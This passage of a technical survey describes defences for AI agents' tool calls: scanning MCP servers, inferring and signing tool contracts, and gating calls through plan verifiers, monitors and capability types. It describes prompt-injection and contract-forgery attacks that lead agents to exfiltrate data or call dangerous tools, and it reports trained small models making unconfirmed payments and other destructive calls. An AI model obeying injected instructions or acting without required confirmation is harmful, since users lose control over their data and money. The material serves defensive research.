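A team without the source code can run the tool and record what it does. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this with popular MCP servers, using a scanner named SandScope. SandScope places unique marker strings in the server's environment variables, in files and in call arguments. Then it starts the server, asks for the list of tools and calls some of them. If a marker appears in output meant for the model, the tool has passed on data from that source. The scanner also records signs of network use, such as blocked connections.

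Getting the servers to run was the main obstacle. Of 100 popular repositories, the researchers could prepare 91 for scanning and completed a basic scan of 35. Of the other 56, 31 failed to start, 19 failed to build, and 6 failed during calls. The researchers then ran a more thorough scan on 33 of the 35 and found markers in the output of 12. These markers aren't necessarily signs of vulnerabilities, since a server that repeats the user's input in an error message also counts.

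For the same 33 repositories, Tan and colleagues compared the network use suggested by the tools' names, descriptions and schemas with what they observed:

| | Network activity observed | None observed |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata suggests network use | 5 | 14 |
| Metadata doesn't suggest it | 4 | 10 |

The four repositories with unexpected activity are the ones to investigate. In one of them, a desktop configuration tool tried to connect to an outside host, although nothing in its metadata suggested that it used the network. Some of the four mismatches may come from errors by the program that labelled the metadata. The declarations of the 14 repositories with no observed activity may still be accurate, because a tool may use the network only with a valid login or particular arguments.

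The 10 repositories in the last cell haven't been cleared either. "This tool never sends data out" is a claim about every possible call, and a test covers only the calls that someone made. Testing can therefore disprove the claim if it detects a connection, but it can't prove the claim, however many runs show none. Tan and colleagues state that a scan without findings doesn't prove there is no data flow.

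A scan can miss an effect for several ordinary reasons. SandScope skips tools whose names or descriptions suggest that they delete, write or execute something. This is sensible for an automatic scanner, but the tools with the most important declarations never run. The scanner also can't recognise a marker that a tool has encrypted or summarised. Some effects depend on the data. If the shop tests `issue_refund` with a customer who has no saved email address, it won't see the confirmation email.

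A malicious author can exploit all of this by writing harmful code that runs only on a certain input or when it detects signs of a real deployment.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how much their own testing missed. They injected 51 defects into real benchmark tools, and their checker caught 11, missed 33 and could not score the other 7. In 29 of the 33 misses, the contract already had a clause covering the defect, but no test call made the tool behave differently, either because the calls never reached the altered code or because the alteration had no effect. Better contracts wouldn't have helped much in those cases because the tests lacked a call that exposed the defect.

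The checker was more reliable when it raised an alarm. All 25 of its alarms on injected defects were correct, though it flagged 2 of 5 harmless cases designed to look suspicious. In one of those cases, it set a reservation's baggage count to the value it already had, detected no change, and flagged the tool for ignoring the argument.

Bellibatlu and colleagues record a clause as untestable if the checker could not grade it, which happened in 96 of 180 results on one benchmark. A team should do the same with its own contracts, because a report of "no violations" is misleading if half of the clauses were never tested.

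Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, tested how much each kind of evidence adds. They used 16 MCP tools, 8 harmless ones and 8 malicious variants of real open-source tools. The malicious variants kept the original descriptions and still did their advertised jobs. One converted PDFs correctly, for example, but also sent the text to someone else. ToolGuardian collects four layers of evidence and turns them into simple facts, including a fact for any mismatch between declared and observed effects. Fixed logical rules then decide whether to admit the tool:

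| Evidence, each row adding to the last | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description and documentation | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 50% |
| System calls during a run | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 81% |
| Effects seen in a run with simulated services | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 88% |
| Source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 81% |

With descriptions alone, the rules did no better than chance. Observing the tools removed the false alarms and caught one more malicious tool. Adding the source code exposed another, perhaps because the code contained branches that no test had exercised, but it also led the rules to reject two harmless tools with powerful abilities. One was a terminal controller that can run programs and capture the screen, abilities it may well need.

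With 8 tools in each group, a single tool moves these figures by 12.5 percentage points, so the ranking of the last two rows isn't reliable. A user might also score the rules lower than the table does. The rules never admitted a harmless tool without restrictions, at any level of evidence. They restricted the harmless tools they didn't reject, and Ravindran and Deochake count those restrictions as correct.

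### Inferring a contract from documentation and traces

Most tools have no contract to check. Babu and Iyer's system, Contract2Tool, uses a language model to write one from the tool's name, description, schema, documentation and execution traces. A trace records a call and the state of the task before and after it. Anything new in the state after the call is an effect of the tool.

Babu and Iyer found that documentation was good for preconditions but poor for effects:

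| Evidence | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) | Contracts fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0.77 | 0.86 | 43% |
| Name, description and schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 54% |
| The same plus documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 51% |
| Documentation and traces (Claude Opus 4.8) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 77% |

The first three rows are averages over several models, and the last row is for the strongest model alone, so part of the final improvement may come from the model. Still, the researchers give a plausible reason why traces help. According to its documentation, a calendar search returns a list of events. The next tool needs the identifier of a particular event, and the trace shows that the search supplied it.

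As in the planner's contracts, an effect here is only a fact that later steps can use, such as having an event identifier. A trace of `write_file` in this format might record that the file now exists, but it would omit the message to the metrics service. The traces also came from simulated tools and mostly from successful runs. Failed calls would reveal more about missing preconditions, and logs from a real system would contain few examples of rare behaviour.

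Inference also can't expose a false description if the description is its main evidence. If a PDF converter is described as working locally, the model will presumably write a contract for a local converter. The contract is best treated as a draft that states the tool author's claims in a form programs can test. The shop can then compare the draft with the code or a sandbox run. Babu and Iyer likewise recommend keeping human review, especially for tools that send, delete or share things, and their models' weak performance on risk labels supports this.

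### Human review before publication

OpenAI reviews plugins before listing them in the directory that ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex share. A plugin can include an MCP server, and OpenAI's *Plugins* documentation requires the author to set `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` correctly and to justify each value in detail. According to the documentation, wrong or missing hints are a common reason for rejection. Many authors apparently get their hints wrong even when they know someone will check them.

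This is stricter than MCP, where every hint is optional. Having to justify each value in writing should also make authors think harder about borderline cases such as refunds.

OpenAI interprets the read-only label more strictly than MCP does. A tool may carry the label only if it has no side effects and is safe to retry. An action that sends data outside the current boundary, such as posting a message or uploading a file, must count as a write so that the host can ask for confirmation. Under MCP's definition, an author could argue that a PDF converter that uploads files is read-only. An author who wants the same server to work everywhere should follow the stricter reading, because the worst result is an extra confirmation dialog.

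Authors don't have to justify the fourth hint, `idempotentHint`, as they do the other three. Under the guidelines, tools should instead be safe to retry where possible, or explicitly indicate when a retry may repeat an effect.

If a plugin requires a login, its author must give OpenAI's reviewers a demo account with full features and sample data so that they can try the tools. As in any test run, a tool could behave well for that account and differently for everyone else, and the operator of a remote server can still change its code after the review. OpenAI also verifies the identity of whoever submits the plugin, which gives a dishonest author something to lose. It may remove a plugin for hidden behaviour that it discovers later, but by then users may have been running the tool for months.

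## Enforcing a contract when the agent calls a tool

Even an accurate declaration protects nobody until a gate acts on it. A gate can control which tools the model is shown, check the model's plan, check each call just before it runs, or check code the agent has written.

### The condition every gate has to meet

Enforcement starts with complete mediation, which means that the agent must be able to change things outside the conversation only through calls the gate has allowed. A gate in front of `issue_refund` gives a shop little protection if the agent also has a terminal and a copy of the payment key.

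Complete mediation isn't enough, because the gate may approve a call without knowing everything the call does. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, write the missing requirement like this:

```text
Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a)
```

Here `a` is an action, such as a refund call with its arguments, and `S` is the current state of the agent, its tools and its settings. `Req(a)` is the set of effects the gate has verified as requested. `Eff(S, a)` is the set of effects the action has in that state. ⊆ means that everything in the left-hand set is also in the right-hand one, so a call may omit effects the gate approved but may not add others.

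For a refund, `Req(a)` might contain changes to the shop's balance, the customer's card and the stock count. If someone at the shop then turns on refund emails, the same call also sends a message to the customer. Although the action is the same, the condition no longer holds because the state has changed.

When it does hold, the rest of the argument is short. The gate allows an action only if `Req(a)` lies within `P`, the authority that is active at that moment, and `P` always lies within `B`, a ceiling that the user fixed at the start:

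```text
Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B
```

No effect can therefore exceed the ceiling, provided that the agent can't modify the gate itself.

Zhang and Zhang also construct a case in which the condition fails. A coding agent may read a repository, edit its source code and run tests, but has no network tool. The software around the agent then reloads its configuration and adds a network tool without notifying the gate. The agent runs the tests and directs their output to the new server. The gate allows the call because running tests is permitted, and the output leaves the machine. The gate applies its rule correctly, but its information about the agent is outdated, so it will allow the same call every time.

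The ceiling matters for companies that give an agent more authority as it performs well. Suppose the shop raises the agent's refund limit after a hundred correct refunds. An attacker who controls the agent can make it issue those refunds. Against an attacker, the shop's real limit is therefore the highest one the agent can earn on its own, not today's limit. Earned authority can still reduce the damage from ordinary mistakes. For a tighter bound against attackers, the shop has to make the increase depend on something the agent can't produce, such as a manager's signature.

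### Hiding tools from the model

A gate can act before the model chooses anything, by controlling which tools it can choose from. Iyer and Babu call their version of this Risk-Aware Causal Gating. It uses their planner's contracts, with their risk levels and authorization facts. Before each step, the gate does the following:

1. It searches for the lowest-scoring path of tools from the known facts to the goal.
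2. It takes the tools on that path that can run now.
3. It removes any medium- or high-risk tool whose authorization facts are missing.
4. If no tool is left, it shows the lowest-risk trusted tool that can supply a missing authorization fact. If there is no such tool, it shows nothing risky and asks for outside help.

The score of a path is its number of steps plus λ times its total risk, where a low-risk tool counts 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The default value of λ is 2.

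Suppose a user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget and send the reply. The contracts might look like this, with the facts simplified:

| Tool | Risk | Requires | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_emails` | 0 | sender's name | email found |
| `read_email` | 0 | email found | email text, recipient confirmed |
| `create_draft` | 1 | email text | draft |
| `send_email` | 4 | draft, and recipient confirmed as authorization | email sent |

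The only path uses all four tools and scores 4 + 2 × 5 = 14. At the start only `search_emails` can run, so the model receives only that tool. It then receives `read_email`, then `create_draft`, and finally `send_email`, whose authorization fact has existed since the second step.

The authorization check changes which tool the agent sees if the agent has found the email and the user has already written a draft. The shortest path is now `send_email` alone, with a score of 1 + 2 × 4 = 9. A filter that considered only usefulness would show `send_email`, but the gate removes it because the recipient isn't confirmed yet. That leaves no tools, so the gate shows `read_email` instead.

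λ affects the choice of route only if there is a safer route. A single step through a high-risk tool scores 1 + 4λ, while six low-risk steps score 6, so the search returns the longer route once λ exceeds 1.25. In the email task, every route ends in `send_email`, so λ does not affect the choice.

Iyer and Babu tested the gate with a simulated worst-case agent, which obeys an injected instruction whenever it can see the tool in question. They compared five ways of choosing which of 100 tools to show:

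| Tools shown | Risky tools visible per step | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26 | 100% |
| The ten best matches for the request's wording | 2.66 | 100% |
| Every tool that can run now | 1.51 | 75% |
| The next tool on the path | 0.20 | 25% |
| The next tool on the path, if authorized | 0.18 | 0% |

The agent completed every task under all five methods. But with λ at 0.5, the search selected some risky shortcuts that the gate then withheld, and half of the tasks that needed authorization failed.

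Seven real models showed the same drop from 25% to zero, and used about 17% more tokens with the authorization check. Exactly 20 of the 80 tasks in the attack test contained a shortcut to a risky tool, so the 25% reflects how Iyer and Babu built the test. The test shows that the mechanism works, but doesn't estimate how often attacks would succeed elsewhere.

Hiding a tool also doesn't enforce the contract by itself. The host must refuse every call to a hidden tool, because a model can write a call to a tool it can't see, perhaps after an email mentions the name. When Iyer and Babu let injected text create authorization facts, which normally only trusted steps can create, the attack success rate rose from zero back to 25%, as if there were no authorization check. Their benchmark is lenient about authorization, since reading a file is enough to establish `deletion_approved`, whereas a shop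 should get that fact from a person.

### Checking the plan before anything runs

In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its plan as a small program with branches. An automated verifier checks the plan against the tools' contracts and the company's policies before any tool runs.

In one of their examples, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The model's plan looks up the reservation, calculates how long ago the customer booked it, and cancels it if it was less than 24 hours. The airline also requires the agent to check first that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip. The verifier follows every branch and records what the agent would know at each point. On the branch that leads to the cancellation, the reservation exists and is less than 24 hours old, but the plan contains no check for past flights. The verifier rejects the plan and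 gives the model the reason, and the model tries again, up to eight times.

For each call in the plan, the verifier has to prove an implication:

```text
what is known at this point, and the branch condition
    ⇒  the tool's precondition
```

Most of what is known comes from the postconditions of earlier tools. The verifier also checks that the plan can't get stuck halfway and that every branch obeys the policies. A policy can specify where a value must come from. For example, a refund amount must come from a reservation lookup, so a plan in which the model makes up the amount fails.

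A plan check can also require a later step. For example, the verifier can reject any plan that includes a goodwill refund but no step after it to record the reason. A gate that checks one call at a time can block a goodwill refund that lacks a ticket number, but it can't make the agent record the reason afterwards.

The model may still depart from its plan, so Soteria also has a monitor that compares each proposed call with the contracts, the policies and the calls made so far. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for a permitted way to continue. The researchers added the parts one at a time on 50 airline tasks. In the table, a success is a completed task without a violation:

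| Version | GPT-5.4 mini: violations | Success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Verified plan | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Verified plan with reusable sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| The same with the monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Plan verification alone prevented few violations, and the monitor prevented the rest. The monitor is the better choice for a team with time to build only one.

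Over 207 tasks and four models, Soteria had no violations, whereas every other method had some on each benchmark. With Claude Opus 4.6, it succeeded on 90.4% of retail tasks, compared with 46.5% for the best alternative. But the researchers counted violations of the same rules that the monitor enforces, so breaking a rule that nobody wrote down would be neither blocked nor counted. Each benchmark needed 24 to 41 formal rules, which took a few hours to produce with a model's help. The researchers corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

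Enforcement also reduced task completion and raised costs. In a set of 43 longer tasks on files, documents and the terminal, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% without a guardrail and 18.6% with Soteria. If completions with violations don't count, the rate without a guardrail was only 11.6%. On the airline tasks, the same model cost about 80 cents per task with Soteria and 32 cents without it, because Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer replies.

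### Checking each call against the user's request

Some information needed to enforce a contract doesn't exist until the agent is about to call the tool. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on for sending email. Its code always calls `send_email(body)`, and plain-English instructions tell the model how to write the body. A harmless version uses a fixed template. A malicious version has the same code, but its instructions tell the model to copy a password into the message. A reviewer can't distinguish the two from the code, but a gate that runs just before the call can check the actual message.

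PACE checks calls at that moment:

1. The host converts the user's request into permissions with limits on purpose, resource, arguments, budget and time. It uses only the user's own message, so nothing the model writes can widen the permissions.
2. When the model proposes a call, PACE freezes the arguments so that they can't change after the check.
3. It works out the call's concrete effects from the tool's declared schema, and refuses the call if the tool or any argument has no schema.
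4. It compares each effect with the permissions. It also traces whether secrets or untrusted text may have influenced the call, which is a form of information-flow control.
5. It allows, blocks or modifies the call, and records the outcome for later checks.

If a support worker asks for a 30-dollar refund on one order, the permission might cover a single refund of up to 30 dollars on that order's payment. ToolFence derives permissions from the request in a similar way. It is vulnerable when a worker pastes an attacker's text into the request, and PACE presumably is too.

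The researchers tested PACE on eight security benchmarks with three models. Across 79 combinations of model and attack type, it had the lowest attack success rate in 62, tied for lowest in 14, and did worse than another defence in 3. On AgentDojo, the benchmark for prompt injection, the results for the most successful group of attacks were:

| Model | Attack success, undefended | With PACE | Tasks completed, undefended | With PACE |
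|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 48.0% | 0.0% | 62.6% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.8% | 5.1% | 75.7% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100.0% | 8.1% | 73.8% | 72.1% |

The largest loss of utility on any full benchmark was 2.92 percentage points, for Qwen. Security results were less consistent. On the InjecAgent benchmark, the worst group of attacks still succeeded 30.8% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna, down from 50.5%.

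Li and colleagues also ran an automated attack search that adapts to the defence. It succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without PACE and on none with it. With so few targets, the true success rate with PACE could still be as high as about 11%.

A separate test on 1,167 cases with Qwen showed how much each check reduces task completion. On the AgentDojo cases, checking effects against permissions was enough to reduce attack success from 37.4% to zero, and task completion fell from 76.8% to 64.6%. Tracing influence alone also stopped every attack, but completion fell to 13.6%.

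The small losses on the full benchmarks may not carry over to other tasks. On the subset of cases from AgentDyn, another of the eight benchmarks, completion fell from 66.7% to 33.3% with the complete system. The same model lost less than 3 points on the full AgentDyn benchmark, and the researchers note that the subset has a different mix of tasks. A company should test a gate like this on its own tasks before relying on the published figure.

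PACE's proofs cover a stricter version than the one used in the experiments. The tested version can release a call that the influence check blocked if the permission check accepts it, and it can repair a call without checking the new effects. These exceptions help it complete more tasks, and the researchers disclose the difference. The proofs also assume that each schema covers the tool's real effects, so `Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a)` has to hold here too.

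### Tools that run arbitrary code

Many agents have a tool that runs whatever code the model writes, such as a terminal or a Python interpreter. An accurate declaration for such a tool would include everything its process has permission to do. If `Req(a)` contains every possible effect, the gate must either refuse all calls or approve them without a meaningful check.

A sandbox around each request can limit the damage. Another option is to accept code only in a language whose compiler can determine what each piece of code may access. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with TACIT, an MCP server that accepts small Scala 3 programs. It compiles each program and runs it only if compilation succeeds.

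In TACIT, a capability is a value in the program that gives access to a resource, such as a file or a network host. Code without the capability can't reach the resource. The compiler also records in a function's type which capabilities the function may use. A function of type `String -> Int` uses none, while one of type `String ->{f} String` may use the file `f`.

This approach is close to the effect systems of the 1980s. Because the agent submits its code before any of it runs, the compiler can reject code that violates the contract.

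Suppose the shop's agent has to work with a file that contains a secret key. TACIT puts the contents in a wrapper named `Classified`. The wrapper's `map` method applies a function to the contents, but only if that function uses no capabilities:

```scala
val secret = readClassified("key.txt")

secret.map(s => s.length)            // compiles
secret.map(s => { f.write(s); s })   // error: uses the file f
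```

The result of the first call is still in the wrapper. If the agent prints it, the user sees the number, but the model receives only `Classified(****)`. The agent can also pass a classified document to a separate, trusted model for a summary, which is also returned in a wrapper.

Access to ordinary files is temporary. The agent requests access to one folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any program that would keep that access after the block ends. The library checks the exact file paths while the program runs, since they may not be available at compile time. TACIT also forbids features such as unchecked type casts, which could hide a capability from the compiler. The compiler is conservative, so it rejects some harmless code.

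Odersky and colleagues tried to make agents leak secrets from a sample project. Each model faced 120 trials that combined an ordinary task with an injection, and 11 in which the user asked for the secrets directly or under false pretences. With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in 2 of the 131 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11, including 8 of the 11 user requests for secrets. The injections rarely worked even without the wrapper, so most of the evidence for TACIT here comes from the user requests.

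Writing Scala didn't make the agents noticeably worse. On simulated airline and retail tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On a benchmark of real software bugs, the one model tested solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it. In the airline and retail tests, at most 8% of the programs needed a retry because of compilation errors.

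The guarantee ends when the agent's code starts another program. The compiler has no information about what that program does, so the only protection left is a list of permitted commands. Such a list is easy to get wrong. The researchers mention `sbt`, a build tool for Scala, as an example of a safe command, but `sbt` runs code from the project's own build file, so an agent that can edit that file can run any code. They recommend adding a sandbox where security is critical. The types also can't prevent ordinary mistakes, such as overwriting the wrong file in a folder that the agent is allowed to write to.

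### Showing the declarations to the model

It would be simpler to show the model what each tool does and train it to behave accordingly. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tested this on models with up to 4 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on modest hardware. Every tool in their simulated world has one of four effects, and each effect comes with a rule:

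| Effect | Meaning | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from its arguments alone | Don't call it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Looks at data without changing it | Don't repeat it unless something may have changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Read the current data first |
| Destructive | Deletes data, reaches people or moves money | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

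This definition of "destructive" is more useful for a shop than MCP's, because it clearly includes refunds and emails. Each tool also declares whether it is idempotent and which data it reads and writes. A program can then replay an agent's calls and find violations without a human or a second model to judge them.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on about 21,000 examples. Roughly 6,000 were correct solutions to office tasks in the simulated world, and the rest came from public collections of tool use. Before training, the model made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks. After training, it made none, and its task completion rate rose from 53% to more than 99%.

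They then gave the model 547 tasks in an online shop, with 17 tools that were not in the training data. Before training, it made 7 unconfirmed destructive calls on these tasks. After training on the same kind of data, it made 37. After training on a cleaned-up selection of public examples, it made 24 and often paid for a purchase without asking. That selection raised the share of completed tasks from 74% to 83%, so a team that measured only completion would have missed the problem.

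The likely reason is that these versions of the model saw only the tools' names, descriptions and parameters, not the declarations the researchers had used to build and score the tasks. The model seems to have learned to ask before calling certain office tools, rather than before doing anything destructive.

Kovalenko and Redchych therefore trained another version with each tool's effect in its description, and gave the office tools different names in a third of the simulated examples. Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19, which was not a statistically significant difference. Another version, trained to decline requests that none of its tools could fulfil, made 64 such calls. Three other small models also got worse after training on the cleaned-up data. Their unconfirmed calls rose from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6 and from 2 to 39.

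Larger models may do better, since displaying each tool's privilege did reduce their over-privileged choices, though it didn't eliminate them.

A gate that used the same declarations would have held all 24 calls, because its rule depends on the declared effect, not on whether the tool is familiar. It would also hold a call that a prompt injection led the model to propose, as long as nobody had tampered with the declaration.

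Training improves the model's choice of calls, which a gate cannot do. On the shop tasks, the trained model made fewer unnecessary calls and wrote about a third as much text as the untrained one. A model that usually asks before a refund is also blocked by the gate less often. Showing the model the declarations therefore makes sense, but the gate should enforce the confirmation rule whether or not the model follows it.

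## Protecting contracts from forgery and keeping them up to date

A gate that acts on contracts depends on the contracts being correct, not on the model resisting prompt injections, so an attacker can target the contracts. If an attacker alters a dangerous tool's contract to make the tool look harmless and useful, the gate will offer the tool to the model without the attacker having to deceive the model. Contracts also become wrong without an attack, as authors release new versions of their tools and companies change their settings.

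In *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) studied forgery with their own gate, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, which shows the model a risky tool only if the tool is on the path to the goal and is authorized. The gate's only information about a tool is the tool's contract. Forged contracts could come from a third-party registry or a poisoned tool description. A tool can also depart from an honest contract when it runs.

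### ContractGuard's three checks

Iyer and Suresh Babu's defence, ContractGuard, corrects the contracts before the gate uses them. It needs a trusted reference, which is a signed copy of the approved contract for every tool. It then makes three checks:

1. **Who signed the contract?** If the signer isn't trusted, ContractGuard substitutes the reference contract. If the reference has no contract for that tool, ContractGuard drops the tool.
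2. **Do the fields match the reference?** ContractGuard compares the preconditions, effects, risk level and authorization facts, and restores any that differ. This catches a contract that has a trusted signature but claims too much.
3. **Do the realized effects match the declared ones?** After a tool runs, ContractGuard discards any fact in its result that the contract doesn't declare. If an email reader is supposed to produce only the text of an email, its result can't also establish that a manager approved a refund.

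Each check closes a gap that the previous ones leave open. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded as Iyer and Suresh Babu added the checks one at a time:

| Problem | No checks | Signer | Signer and fields | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An untrusted party forges a contract | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A trusted signer's contract claims an authorization fact the tool may not create | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
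| The contract is honest, but the tool returns such a fact when it runs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| The last two together | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

These attacks were scripted to match the checks, so the clean pattern isn't surprising. In a harder test, Iyer and Suresh Babu let the attacker choose the attack. They targeted 8 high-risk tools from the benchmark's 100 and listed every combination of four choices for each: which signer to use, which of the four fields to alter, how to forge an authorization fact through another tool, and when the injected instruction arrives. That gives 2 × 2⁴ × 4 × 2 = 256 alterations per target, or 2,048 in all. They used the same simulated worst-case agent as in their tests of the gate.

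The search found a successful alteration for seven of the eight targets with no checks, with only the first check, and with the first two. The eighth tool could get legitimate authorization in its task, so reaching it didn't count as an attack. With all three checks, none of the 256 alterations worked on any target. The search tried every alteration on the list, so this result is certain for those alterations, but it doesn't cover attacks that weren't listed.

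The search also improved the defence. An early version of the second check covered only the authorization facts a tool produces. The search got past it by keeping the trusted signature and deleting the authorization that a dangerous tool requires, so Iyer and Suresh Babu extended the check to all four fields. Anyone who builds a contract checker should probably run a similar search, since it needs few resources and isn't limited by the designer's assumptions about what an attacker will try.

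Finally, they replaced the simulated agent with six hosted models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-OSS-120B, and ran them with no checks and with all three. Without checks, forged contracts led every model to call the dangerous tool in all 24 trials, and misbehaviour at run time did so in 21 of 24. The other three trials involved the tool with legitimate authorization. With all three checks, no attack succeeded on any model. The identical results suggest that these models called the tool whenever it was visible to them, so the protection came entirely from the gate.

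### Which fields need the most protection

Changing a tool's risk label often achieves nothing, because the gate first finds the tools that lead to what the user asked for and checks risk and authorization only for those. If a user asks for a summary of an email, `send_email` isn't one of those tools, so the gate won't show it even if an attacker has relabeled it as low-risk.

To put `send_email` on the path, the attacker has to make it look like a way to get a summary. That takes a false effect and a false precondition together. With the false effect alone, the tool still needs a draft that doesn't exist yet. With the false precondition alone, the tool could run immediately but wouldn't lead to a summary. Iyer and Suresh Babu altered the fields separately, without ContractGuard, and averaged the results over the eight targets:

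| Altered field | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Preconditions and effects together | 1.00 |
| Risk label | 0.25 |
| Required authorization | 0.25 |
| Preconditions | 0.00 |
| Effects | 0.00 |

Another of their tables gives 0.00 for altering the risk label alone, and they don't reconcile this with the 0.25. The 0.00 probably comes from tasks in which the dangerous tool was off the path. The 0.25 would fit a set of tasks in which two of the eight tools were already on it. A tool on the path only has to pass the authorization check, and a false risk label is enough for that.

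This matters for a support desk, where `issue_refund` is on the path whenever a customer wants money back, so the risk label needs more protection there than the averages suggest. It's also unclear why false preconditions and effects were enough without a false risk label, since the authorization check should still have withheld the tool. In their main attack, Iyer and Suresh Babu also lowered the label to get past that check.

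They are still right in their broader conclusion that a reviewer who checks only the risk labels will miss the most effective forgeries. Making the gate more averse to risk does not help either. When they raised λ, the weight that the gate's path search gives to risk, from 0 to 100, the forged shortcut succeeded at every setting.

### Two limits of ContractGuard

The benchmark is symbolic, meaning its tools add facts to a list rather than send emails or move money. The third check deletes undeclared facts from that list so they can't unlock further tools, but it runs after the tool has acted and can't reverse a real effect such as a payment. Iyer and Suresh Babu recommend combining it with an earlier safeguard, such as a dry run, a sandbox or human confirmation.

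ContractGuard also assumes that nobody has compromised the reference. An attacker who can rewrite the reference can make ContractGuard replace accurate contracts with the attacker's versions. The shop still benefits, because it has one reference to guard instead of a hundred separate claims.

On honest contracts, ContractGuard dropped no tools and didn't lower task completion. But these contracts all matched the reference, so the test didn't cover tools that change for a good reason. If a tool did change, ContractGuard would restore its old contract until somebody updated the reference.

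### What signatures add

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that a signature proves who published a particular set of bytes, but not what those bytes do when they run. A contract can therefore be false even if it, or the tool it describes, is signed. Remote attestation of the running program doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to find out what the program does.

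MCP has no built-in way for a host to verify that a tool's definition is unchanged, and according to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, current clients don't alert users when a definition changes. Several proposals would fill this gap:

- Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, have the author sign each version of a tool's definition. The client stores the version number and a fingerprint of the approved definition. It asks the user again if the version is new, or if the content has changed under the same version number.
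- In *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a server publishes a signed document at a standard address, and the host verifies it before using the server. Public servers don't publish such documents yet, so for now the host relies on a manifest that someone has signed locally.
- *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) adds a log that only accepts new entries. Each entry affects a single value computed from the whole log, so deleting or editing an old entry changes that value.
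- Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, an individual's draft for an internet standard, proposes signing every message as well as the tool definitions.

A shop can use the log to show later which contract was in force when a refund went out. An auditor can confirm that an entry is in the log without recomputing all of it. The work grows with the logarithm of the log's length, so checking one entry in a log of a million takes about 20 steps. The shop has to keep copies of the computed value somewhere else, because otherwise an attacker who controls the log can rebuild it from the beginning without being detected.

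### How quickly tools change

Tools change often, and most of the changes are probably honest. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared early and recent versions of MCP servers and found that 54.6% of the original tools had changed, with 32.5% modified and 22.1% deprecated.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the official MCP registry as it stood in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address between versions. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning that the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. And 370 servers, or 4.2%, had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan believes most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a host can distinguish a migration from a takeover. The registry doesn't store tool definitions,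 so it can't show whether the tools themselves changed.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) found, using 89 days of registry history, that re-checking only the servers that had changed most often would have missed most of the servers whose descriptions changed next. About 12% of server records changed within 30 days, and the most active 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes. But re-checking the 5% with the most past description changes would have covered only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. About half of all servers with a later description change were new arrivals with no history to rank. Bharti recommends re-checking a server whenever the fingerprint of its description changes, and re-checking all servers periodically.

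A re-check also has to use current data. Of the 18,543 verdicts from Bharti's scanner, 747 referred to descriptions no longer in the registry. About half of those were out of date from the start because the scanner had been reading an old copy.

### ToolContractGate

Gupta (2026), in *ToolContractGate*, ties each contract to a version and to a file that someone approved. The file is an OpenAPI specification, a standard description of a web service's operations and their arguments. The contract stores the file's SHA-256 fingerprint, a short value that changes if anyone edits even one character. When the gate starts, it computes the fingerprint again and compares the two. For each call, it then makes ten checks:

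| Check | What counts as a violation | Default verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | No contract has the requested ID | Block |
| Version | The contract doesn't allow the requested version | Block |
| Tool name | The request names a different tool from the contract | Block |
| Permissions | The request lacks a required permission | Block |
| Arguments | The arguments don't fit the schema | Block |
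| Fingerprint | The approved file was missing or different at startup | Block |
| Side effects | The request declares a stronger effect than the contract allows | Block |
| Confirmation | The contract requires confirmation and the request states that there was none | Block |
| Size | The request is too large | Warn |
| Audit class | The request declares a less sensitive class than the contract | Hold for review |

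The most severe violation determines the verdict. A team can run the gate in shadow mode, where it records verdicts but lets every call through. This is a sensible way to start, because the team learns how many legitimate calls the gate would have stopped.

Gupta wrote 45 synthetic cases, 35 with a fault and 10 without. The gate flagged all 35 faulty cases and none of the safe ones. It blocked 29, held 3 for review and let 3 go ahead with a warning. Checking the arguments against the schema caught only 8 of the 35.

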